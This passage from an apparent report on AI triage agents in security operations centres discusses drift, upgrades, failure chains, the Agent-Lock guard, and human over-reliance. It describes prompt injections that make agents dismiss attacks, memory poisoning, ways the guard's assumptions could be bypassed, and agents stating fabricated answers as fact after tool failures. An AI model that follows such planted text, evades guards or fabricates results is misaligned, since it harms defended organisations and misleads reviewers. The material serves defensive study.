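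The later version of the study included non-primes and still found a large fall in accuracy, which the critics' explanation doesn't fully account for. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of ordinary non-primes are even. The March model may have recognised the easy cases and guessed on the hard ones, in which case both results are right.

For a SOC, the distinction between lost ability and changed behaviour matters mainly when choosing a repair. If the model still has the ability, better instructions may restore the old behaviour. Until someone finds those instructions, the agent makes the same mistakes as if the ability were gone. The critics accept this and warn that a change in behaviour can break products built on a model.

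More recent upgrades have also made models better at some tasks and worse at others. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the version labels to check the method, they found no reliable changes.

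| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
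| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade reliably reduced accuracy on some questions, even when average accuracy rose. None of the questions involved security alerts, but the same could easily happen with them. An upgraded agent might improve on phishing, which fills much of the queue, and get worse on a rare kind of intrusion. The SOC therefore needs separate results for each alert type.

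The drop in the last row of the table is mostly due to formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in presentation. Differences that a human reader might not notice could break a program that extracts the verdict from the agent's answer, so the program should escalate any alert whose verdict it can't read.

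### When the surrounding system changes

An organisation can cause drift without changing the model. A renamed log field or an expired password for a connected tool can make the agent's searches return nothing. Adding a sentence to the standing instructions to fix one type of alert may also change the agent's verdicts on other types.

Stored notes from past cases are a less obvious risk, because a model may have to use notes that a different model wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model condensed 48 invented histories into notes, and both models then answered questions using each set of notes.

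| Model answering | Correct, using its own notes | Correct, using the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Both models did better with Qwen's notes, which in an earlier check had kept 86% of the necessary evidence, compared with 65% for Llama's. An organisation that replaces a weaker model with a stronger one may gain less than it expects, because the new model will be working from notes with the old one's omissions. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help. When the models instead recorded facts in a fixed set of fields, accuracy hardly depended on which model recorded them, though the researchers had designed those fields to suit the task.

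The software that finds relevant notes can also fail silently. Many systems turn each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for notes whose embeddings are close to the question's. Goyal and Ray upgraded the model that produces the embeddings. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points when they re-embedded every note, but by only 5.0 when they re-embedded half. The old and new embeddings had the same length, so the system kept running without an error message.

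The histories were artificial and both models were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to a SOC. The risk of inheriting poor notes probably does carry over, because no model can recover a fact that the previous model left out of its notes.

### How serious is drift?

Practitioners disagree about how much drift matters. One security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that drift is critical because "the situation in security is constantly changing", but a security chief said the types of attack seen over the past five to ten years "are still largely the same". Most of the 25 practitioners considered the risk manageable.

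Both may be right, because they describe different levels of detail. Password guessing and phishing are decades old, but the addresses, programs and malware families involved keep changing. A detector trained on those details can lose accuracy within a year, whereas an agent that reasons about the behaviour behind them may stay accurate for longer.

Changes in harmless activity can also cause drift. *LAMDA* (2025), which covers more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, lists changes in developers' habits, Android itself and malware authors' tactics as causes. The surge in alerts from coding agents is a similar example.

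The practitioners focused on new attacks and may have underestimated the other causes of drift. They also reported always using up-to-date models and tracking which performed best, but each switch to a better model can make some verdicts worse. For an agent built on a commercial model, upgrades and changes to local systems probably cause sudden drift more often than new kinds of attack do, though no study has compared them directly.

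### Pinning a version

Pinning means asking the supplier for a specific dated version of a model instead of whichever version is current. Pinning is the simplest protection against unannounced changes to the model. It doesn't protect against changes in the alerts or the organisation's systems, and a different model may still answer some requests. In Anthropic's injection test of Fable 5.1, for example, an older model answered about 64% of the requests. A pinned agent also misses any improvements in newer models, including better resistance to prompt injection.

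A pinned version stops working when the supplier retires it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source projects replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of a checked sample of these late replacements were repairs to working products, which implies that about a third of all the replacements were late repairs.

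Longer notice seems to reduce late replacements. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of replacements for its models were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants interface, 13% were late. But moving off that interface meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

A retired model normally returns an error, but the software around it can hide the failure. In about 8% of the replacements Kim checked, the application had failed silently. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A security agent that failed the same way would dismiss every alert if its default answer were "benign".

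An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes. The company in the REFINE study had to run its model this way because privacy rules barred it from sending alert data to outside services. An organisation that does this must pay for the hardware and staff to run the model, and it will still want a better one eventually.

### Staging an upgrade

In a staged upgrade, the old and new models first classify the same alerts, but the SOC acts only on the old model's verdicts. The SOC reviews the alerts on which the models disagree, then gives the new model a small share of the live queue and expands that share if the results remain good. It keeps the old model available so it can switch back if they don't.

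*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint tests replacement models for its question-answering service, which handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months. The team first rejected two candidates that could not reliably produce the required output format, then compared the others with the old model on correctness, speed, style and how often they answered "I don't know". Three people also graded a sample of answers by hand because the automatic graders made mistakes.

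The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, gave an estimated 10 percentage points more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku on the company's own questions. It also answered "I don't know" only 3% of the time, down from 12%. This drop is welcome in customer service, but a SOC would need to check it carefully, because an agent that answers "cannot be determined" less often sends fewer alerts to analysts and may wrongly dismiss some of those it no longer sends.

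Staging means paying for two models during the overlap and having analysts judge the disagreements. It also takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, and that a structured process later cut this to a couple of weeks. A SOC with no tests could use up a 60-day notice period before it finished its first upgrade. e2e-assure, a company that runs SOCs for other organisations, estimates that building the agent is about 10% of the work and testing it is 90%. It sells this service, so its figure for testing may be too high, but few of the projects Kim studied had done much testing, and only 4.5% of their descriptions of model changes mentioned it.

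### Updating the reference data

Neither pinning nor staging helps when the world changes. The organisation then has to update the information the agent relies on, such as lists of machines, examples of past alerts and local rules. It also has to update its test cases, as the outdated simulator of prompt injections showed.

Adjusting a model's threshold does not always correct for drift. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detector for an industrial test system. The detector learned from 2015 data and did much worse in later years. Adjusting its threshold with 2017 data did not fix this, apparently because the system's configuration had changed. Retraining the detector worked better. Monthly retraining also helped the malware detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, raising its detection rate in the last two months from 96.2%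 to 99.5%.

Rewriting a language-model agent's rules and examples is often the equivalent of retraining it. Chen and colleagues recommend building each new set of REFINE's rules from recent alerts and replacing the old set, because old decisions may no longer be right. In their experiments, building each set required past alerts and up to 1,000 test runs of the model.

The first password-theft sample contained just eight threats, so a new sample drawn only from recent alerts could easily include no example of a rare attack. A SOC can keep older attack cases in a separate collection and check whether each one would still deserve escalation today.

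Keeping the original records behind any stored notes also helps. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes without the original histories, the new model never reached 90% of its normal performance. With the histories, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama never did, because it ran out of space before finishing its answers. Old security records contain sensitive information, so an organisation that keeps them has to restrict access and decide when to delete them.

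## How one failure leads to another and to a wrong action

One failure can cause another. Suppose the 02:10 transfer was theft, and an expired password has cut the agent off from the company's register of approved changes (drift). The agent's search of the register returns nothing, so it has no record that the backups moved to another machine last month (context blindness). The intruder has also planted an instruction in a file name to treat such files as backups (prompt injection), and the agent writes that the transfer was the nightly backup (hallucination). It closes the alert and stores the case as an example, which makes it more likely to close the next alert.

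Researchers have measured several of these links, mostly outside security. Apparently nobody has followed a whole chain in a working SOC.

### Missing records and invented explanations

About half of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed blamed hallucination on missing context. One engineer described the problem as "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". The researchers warn that their interviewees know more about security than about language models and may be wrong about the cause. SecurityWeek also argues that an agent may invent a missing fact to reach its goal, but gives no measurements.

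Experiments outside security support the practitioners. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made a tool fail in a chosen way. Across 2,100 runs, the agents got the right answer 46% of the time and stated a wrong answer as fact 17% of the time. In the remaining runs, they reported the failure or gave no result.

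To find out what triggers the false answers, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no warning | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

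Partial data caused almost twice as many false answers as an empty result. In one example, a tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. An agent investigating the 02:10 transfer may therefore be more likely to give a false explanation if its search returns one genuine record of an old backup than if it returns nothing.

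Telling the agents never to make up a value reduced false answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help when the data was partial, since an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* found a similar pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was honest about failures that the tool reported, but when the tool reported success and had blacked out the value, 45% of answers were dishonest. When the model was required to state whether the retrieval had worked before it answered, dishonest answers across all types of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. This is a simple fix for a SOC to try, but it probably works only when the model can detect that something is missing. A careful reader could spot the problem in the tool's replies in this study, but a revenue table with half its data missing looks complete.

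### Planted text that poses as local knowledge

An agent that lacks local knowledge may accept it from any text it finds. For example, a log entry may contain a claim that the security team has approved an activity, which, if true, would justify closing the alert.

Pandey and Bhujang measured part of this link. False claims that someone in authority had approved the activity led the model to label many attacks benign, but blunt orders never did. The claims seem to have misled the model more easily than the orders, but the text containing them also told the model what to conclude, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claim from that of the instruction.

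An agent that can check official records should be better able to judge such a claim. It can search the register for a change that matches the server, time and person named in the log. If there is no match, the claim becomes a reason to escalate. This is still only an argument, because the model in Pandey and Bhujang's tests had no tools for checking records.

The protection also depends on the register. If the register is out of date, a genuine approval will look forged, and an analyst will lose some time. If the connection to the register fails silently, every approval will look forged, or the agent may go back to relying on the log.

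### One change, several error rates

Replacing an agent's model can change how often it hallucinates, how well it searches and how readily it follows planted text. No published study seems to have measured all these effects together in a SOC. Results from ALERT-BENCH show that these effects may be hard to see in the alert queue. Tsegai and colleagues ran their AIDA agent on five open models with the same instructions. The counts below are calculated from their published scores on 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks.

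| Model | Attacks dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated | Investigation load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 | 23.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 | 28.3% |

If a SOC replaced Qwen3.5 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, its analysts would receive a quarter fewer alerts, and 87% of those would still be real attacks. They might well think the new model was better, although it would miss 21 attacks instead of four. If the SOC switched to Llama 3.1 8B instead, analysts would receive about as many alerts as with Qwen3.5, but the agent would miss nine attacks in ten. They would probably notice this switch sooner, because most of the escalated alerts would be harmless.

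A broken connection can also reduce the number of attacks that reach analysts, who could easily mistake the drop for a quiet week. The ReAct agent in ALERT-BENCH dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned nothing, compared with 51.6% overall. If a fault made every search return nothing and the agent dismissed attacks at the higher rate, analysts in a SOC with 20 attacks among 1,000 alerts would see about nine fewer attacks.

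The same fault could raise the other error rates. An agent with no records may invent an explanation, and if it can't reach a register, it can't use it to check a planted claim. Researchers have measured how empty searches affect dismissals, but this combined effect is an inference from the separate results.

### When a wrong closure becomes a precedent

If an agent consults its own past cases, one wrong closure can influence many later verdicts. None of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed was using such a system, so they had no experience of this problem.

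The evidence comes from agents that do other work. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistake can outlive the note that caused it:

1. An agent stores a faulty lesson.
2. The lesson leads it to make a mistake in a later task, and it stores a record of that task.
3. The agent draws a new lesson from the record, and the new lesson contains the old error.

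Deleting the first lesson leaves the record and the second lesson in place. The associations found between earlier and later lessons fit this account but don't prove it.

The researchers also compared ways of storing experience, using three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. In seven of nine comparisons, agents that kept records of what they had done beat agents that kept only the lessons. The researchers' own design kept the records, produced new guidance for each task when useful, and then discarded that guidance. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings.

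Other studies also found that stored errors spread. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), researchers added errors to the initial memory of a driving agent, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors persisted mainly through updates to the memory, and that repairing those updates worked better than repairing only the affected questions and answers. Planted text can persist in the same way. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems and found all of them susceptible.

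The problem could be worse in a SOC. Wang and colleagues' agents learned whether each task had succeeded and stored the result with the record. A SOC usually doesn't learn whether dismissing an alert was right, so it would file a missed attack as a correct closure. It would be safer to use a closure as a precedent only after someone has confirmed it with other evidence. Recording which cases each lesson came from would also let the SOC find and remove everything derived from a mistake.

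### Why stacked checks may disappoint

A second check is an obvious way to interrupt such a chain, but how much it helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same attacks:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses an attack the first has missed

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If their errors share a cause, the second check may miss every attack that the first missed, so together they still miss 10%.

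Most real pairs probably fall in between. Suppose the logs needed to recognise 8% of attacks don't exist, so both checks miss them all, and each check misses another 2% for unrelated reasons. One check alone then misses 10% of attacks and the pair misses about 8.04%, so the second check removes only about a fifth of the misses. Adding more checks that rely on the same logs can't reduce the figure below 8%.

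All five agent designs in ALERT-BENCH missed the same 26 of the 225 attacks. If their errors had been independent, their separate miss rates would have produced about nine shared misses. The designs used the same model and search tools, and some attacks were probably harder to recognise than others.

Combining the five designs would still have helped. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed 11.6% of the attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best single design. But it would have had to run all five, and its investigation load would have been 27.4%. AIDA missed 3.1% with a load of 18.4%, so better searching helped more than combining the designs' decisions.

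*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) directly tested the effect of shared errors. Four programs classified network traffic, and small language models identified the traffic using only the programs' classifications. Zhang made some of the programs report the same wrong answer. When one of the four was wrong, the accuracy of models using a basic prompt fell to between 50% and 72%, mostly because they declined to decide. When three were wrong, a majority vote failed every time, and no unassisted model was right more than 13% of the time.

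Zhang also gave the models a comparison between the raw traffic and known examples, which the faulty programs could not affect. With three programs wrong, accuracy rose to between 84% and 88%. The comparison on its own was right every time, so the improvement came from adding an accurate source of evidence. When Zhang added errors to the comparison, they carried over into the system's results.

Kaynar and colleagues ran into the same limit when they had a stronger model supervise their agents. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the tool had returned partial data. The supervisor acted only after an error, and partial data usually didn't cause one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Checking the final answer against the retrieved data couldn't help much either, because an answer based on half of the rows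 agrees with those rows.

A useful second check therefore needs different evidence. For the 02:10 transfer, a second model that rereads the file server's logs will probably repeat the first model's mistake. A program that queries the backup server to see whether it received any data at 02:10 could expose the mistake.

### Agent-Lock: limits on what an agent may do

A wrong verdict does more immediate damage when the agent can act on it. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that an agent might block a legitimate partner's website or isolate a critical server. An analyst in the same study thought acting too late was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both views are reasonable because some actions are much easier to undo than others.

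In February 2026 Addington presented Agent-Lock, a program that sits between an agent and the tools that carry out its actions. It treats the agent as an untrusted operator and works in four steps:

1. **Clean the input.** The program removes text that looks like instructions from log fields that outsiders can write to, and labels each field with its source.
2. **Require a form.** The agent has to state the action, the target, the reason, the supporting records and a way to undo the action.
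3. **Apply the rules.** The program compares the form with fixed rules and with the company's records of machines, accounts and approved changes. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person to decide.
4. **Limit sequences.** More than three medium-risk actions within a minute also go to a person, and no series of actions may cut off the monitoring or login systems.

One rule blocks any attempt to shut down or isolate a "Tier-0" asset, a system the whole organisation depends on, such as the server that checks everyone's login. The rules are ordinary code, so text in a log entry can influence what the agent proposes but can't change the rules. Checking an action took 54 milliseconds on average, while the model took two to five seconds to produce an answer.

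Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. Twenty were clear threats, 15 were unusual but harmless events, ten contained prompt injections and five were forged logs that implicated the company's own machines. The baseline was GPT-4 with no guard. A second comparison required the form but did not apply Agent-Lock's rules.

| | No guard | Form only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
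| Threats handled correctly | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on harmless events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on injections and forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions refused | – | – | 6% |

A violation is a destructive or incorrect action that the agent carried out. Requiring requests to follow the format made little difference, because a harmful request can follow it perfectly. The rules stopped all the remaining violations but also refused 6% of valid actions. Such a refusal could do harm if it delays containing a real intruder, so passing doubtful actions to a person would be safer than rejecting them outright.

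In a further test, Addington removed the rule that checks how far the program trusts the source of the evidence. Eight of the ten injections then succeeded, compared with none with the rule in place. The result supports checking where a claim comes from, but is hard to reconcile with the violation rates of 18% to 22% in the main test. Perhaps the smaller test counted an injection as successful if it worked in any one of several runs.

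These results are encouraging but narrow. Addington wrote both the cases and the rules, so the rules may fit these cases unusually well. The experiment also tested only the checks on individual actions, not the limits on sequences of actions, which are meant to stop an agent from doing serious damage through several small steps.

### What the safety proof assumes

Addington also proves that Agent-Lock never carries out a disruptive action against a Tier-0 asset, even if an attacker has tampered with a log record. Every action must pass the rule, which blocks all disruptive actions against targets labeled Tier-0, and the log affects neither the label nor the rule. The proof is sound under its assumptions, so its practical value depends on how often they hold.

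Agent-Lock assumes that every Tier-0 asset has the correct label. It treats a machine with no entry in the asset register as Tier-0, which is a sensible default but doesn't help when an entry is wrong. If the company moved its login service to a server that the register still lists as ordinary, the Tier-0 rule would let the agent shut that server down. Agent-Lock is therefore also exposed to context blindness, because it relies on the same kind of local knowledge that the agent often lacks. The default also prevents the agent from isolating an infected laptop that nobody has registered.

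Another assumption is that the tools do exactly what the form describes, with no side effects. But blocking one network address can cut off a critical service that was never named as the target. Agent-Lock's limits on sequences are supposed to prevent this, but they require an accurate map of which systems depend on each other. The proof's list of disruptive actions also includes revoking a user's access and changing network permissions, whereas the sample code for the Tier-0 rule covers only shutting down and isolating machines.

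The proof also assumes that an attacker has tampered with no more than one log record per decision. The Tier-0 rule doesn't need this assumption, which seems unrealistic because anyone who can send one request to a web server can send thousands. The rule ignores the logs, so it would hold however many records the attacker forged. The assumption that the attacker can't edit the register matters more, and an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account might be able to edit it.

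Agent-Lock gives less critical machines weaker protection, allowing a disruptive action on them if the evidence comes from a sufficiently trusted source. In the sample code for blocking an address, the program looks up the trust score of the source the agent named on the form. If the agent hallucinated that source, the program would check the wrong score. To prevent this, the program would have to open the cited record and confirm where it came from.

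The trust scores also change with experience:

new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the action turned out well and 0 if it didn't, and η sets how fast the score changes. With η = 0.1, a source's score of 0.80 rises to 0.82 after a good outcome and falls to 0.72 after a bad one. If the SOC wrongly records a harmful action as a success, the source that misled the agent becomes more trusted, much as a wrong closure becomes a precedent.

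Even with perfect records, Agent-Lock does nothing about an attack that the agent has dismissed. Its rules cover isolating machines, blocking addresses, revoking accounts, stopping programs and changing permissions, but not closing alerts. If the 02:10 transfer was theft and the agent closed the alert after classifying the transfer as a backup, Agent-Lock would have no action to check.

A SOC could extend the design by requiring a dismissal to have its own form, so the program enforces the rule that text from outsiders can't justify closing an alert. Addington did not test this. The change would probably send more alerts to analysts, and it would still fail if the register still listed a backup job that had ended the month before.

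## How often human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes

If the agent mistook the 02:10 theft for a backup and closed the alert, a human reviewer could still catch the mistake. Many organisations count on this, including more than half of the teams in the survey that Vectra AI cites. But reviewers usually see the agent's answer first and may accept it without enough checking, which is known as over-reliance.

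*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to block a harmless address. In an error of omission, which is the greater danger in triage, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how Microsoft's own agent affects the people who work with it. The agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts, had each of them classify 25 emails as malicious or not, and assigned them at random to three groups:

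- Control (52 analysts): the emails came in random order, with no AI.
- Blind (59 analysts): the emails that the agent called malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know an agent had sorted them.
- Aware (56 analysts): the order was the same, and the analysts also saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted one false "malicious" verdict and one false "not malicious" verdict in every queue. To create a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email was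 worth four times as many points as a harmless one.

The table shows how often analysts got each kind of email wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 17% | 46% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called a harmless email malicious | 48% | 54% |
| "Malicious", right | Missed the attack | 18% | 12% |
| "Not malicious", right | Called a harmless email malicious | 35% | 14% |

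A false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, and Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting them without checking. But each analyst saw only one such verdict, so the data are still consistent with an increase of up to 25 percentage points.

The trial also found large gains in productivity. Microsoft's product closes any email it judges harmless, so analysts never see it. Bono estimated the effect of this by combining the aware group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Their F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. About 83% of the productivity gain came from having fewer emails to read, and 17% from seeing the verdicts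 and explanations.

The gains shrink if the agent makes mistakes. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, the F1 score was 0.77. With the same agent, when 20% of the emails were malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono reports that 80% is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

### Should people review what the agent clears?

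Bono concludes that analysts need not review the agent's verdicts, because review takes time and they will probably agree with the agent anyway. The result can also be read as a warning about human review, since analysts who could see the false verdict missed nearly half of the attacks.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, about the same share as in Microsoft's sample. An agent with the 80% accuracy described above flags 120 emails, 96 of them malicious. It clears the other 880, including 24 that are malicious. The table compares the options by applying the error rates from the trial to this example.

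| Arrangement | Emails people read | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 21 | 311 |
| People read only flagged emails | 120 | 36 | 13 |
| People read everything and see the verdicts | 1,000 | 23 | 133 |
| People read everything, with "not malicious" verdicts hidden | 1,000 | 16 | 313 |

Microsoft's recommendation makes sense for a short-staffed team. If reviewers read the 880 cleared emails with the verdicts visible, they would catch 13 more attacks, or one for every 68 emails, and raise 120 more false alarms.

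But the recommended arrangement also misses 36 attacks, compared with 21 without an agent. Bono found no significant loss of detection at this level of accuracy and infers that the productivity gains come without any loss of protection. The data don't establish this, because the share of attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%, or by four percentage points after adjusting for the analysts' experience, and a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm a real loss.

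Many organisations have the third arrangement in mind when they promise human review. It misses about as many attacks as having no agent, though it produces fewer than half as many false alarms. Hiding the "not malicious" verdicts catches the most attacks, but the false alarms return. Hiding them also works only if reviewers can't guess which emails the agent cleared, so the SOC would have to mix those emails with others.

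The analysts were not necessarily careless. A fifth of the emails in each queue were malicious, but only one in 20 of those the agent cleared. Anyone who knows this should want stronger evidence before calling a cleared email malicious, and will then raise fewer false alarms and miss more attacks. A standard measure called d′ separates this kind of caution from the ability to tell attacks from harmless emails:

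d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. For emails the agent cleared, d′ was about 1.34 in the control group and 1.18 in the aware group, a small difference given how few planted errors there were. The agent's verdict mostly changed how much evidence analysts wanted. Simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore probably bring back many of the false alarms. Reviewers need better evidence to reduce both kinds of mistake.

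Reviewers may be worse at catching an agent's real mistakes. Bono planted the errors on emails the agent had judged correctly, and emails that fool an agent are probably harder for people too. But the analysts came from outside Microsoft and lacked the local knowledge that a SOC's own staff could use to correct context blindness, such as when the nightly backups run.

The trial covered only phishing, and every planted error was a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation. None of the experiments described here compares how well reviewers catch hallucination, prompt injection and context blindness. Reviewers probably find model drift the hardest to notice, because they judge one alert at a time.

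### Why reviewers may stop checking

The analysts in Microsoft's trial each worked through a single short queue, so the results can't show how reviewers behave after months with an agent that is usually right. The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expect reviewers to become less careful.

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the team interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red-team specialists and six managers or security chiefs. All had used language models. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses, rated their impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks chosen by the researchers: hallucination, bias, model drift, over-reliance and data leakage.

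Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, above hallucination. The participants feared it mainly because a reviewer who trusts the model too much may let a real attack through. They named seven human causes:

- Analysts with little expertise tend to trust automated suggestions more.
- Constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- People slide into uncritical acceptance as their trust grows.
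- Time pressure makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut.
- Burnout and fatigue leave less energy for critical thinking.
- A wrong explanation can still be coherent and convincing.
- People feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system.

One manager said staff skip a review because it is easier, "and then they skip it again and again". A few participants admitted that they don't always check the model's output.

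In Microsoft's trial, however, analysts with less than a year's experience were better at catching malicious emails than their senior colleagues, by eight to nine percentage points. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. Recent practice at the task may matter more than seniority, though the result doesn't show which group relied more on the agent.

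The interview participants also often didn't use the safeguards they recommended. Almost all of them mentioned retrieval, but only one used it. Some proposed training a model on their own data, but none had done so. Many recommended running models on the organisation's own computers to protect confidential data, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services. One security chief said employees sent data to their private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

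Participants described human review as standing practice, but not the other safeguards. Where those safeguards are missing, reviewers have to catch more of the agent's mistakes.

These are opinions, and the participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check. They volunteered for a study about language models, most worked in Western Europe, and the researchers' list may have made over-reliance seem more important. The committee that reviewed the paper also objected that it labels a finding as based on experience, rather than speculation, if even one participant had encountered it.

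*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a prepared list by analysing 892 Reddit posts from cybersecurity forums. The posters often complained about unreliable answers and the work of checking them, and rarely described giving a model full control. The researchers couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and complaints about checking don't show how often people skip it.

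### Do explanations help?

Many of the practitioners wanted to see the model's reasoning and sources so they could verify its answers. One engineer objected that a model's explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong, and several experiments support that concern.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a written explanation, people with no AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. Experienced users switched to the wrong AI's answer more often, 59.0% of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart.

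In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, participants who saw a wrong AI suggestion made significantly more mistakes than those who saw none, whether the suggestion came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. When wrong suggestions came only as a label, tutors followed them 66% of the time and other participants 76%, so expertise helped only a little.

Explanations sometimes make no difference to how often people agree with an AI. In an experiment on parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), agreement fell from 58.9% to 56.6% when explanations were added, which could easily be chance.

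*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports an experiment closer to SOC work. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, with four kinds of explanation for the AI's recommendations.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
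| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Combining them with a confidence bar worked best, though the difference from the third option was not statistically significant. The experiment had no condition without AI, and Rajhans doesn't report separate results for wrong recommendations, so it's unclear whether the better displays helped people catch mistakes or just persuaded them to follow good advice.

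The effort of checking may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort.

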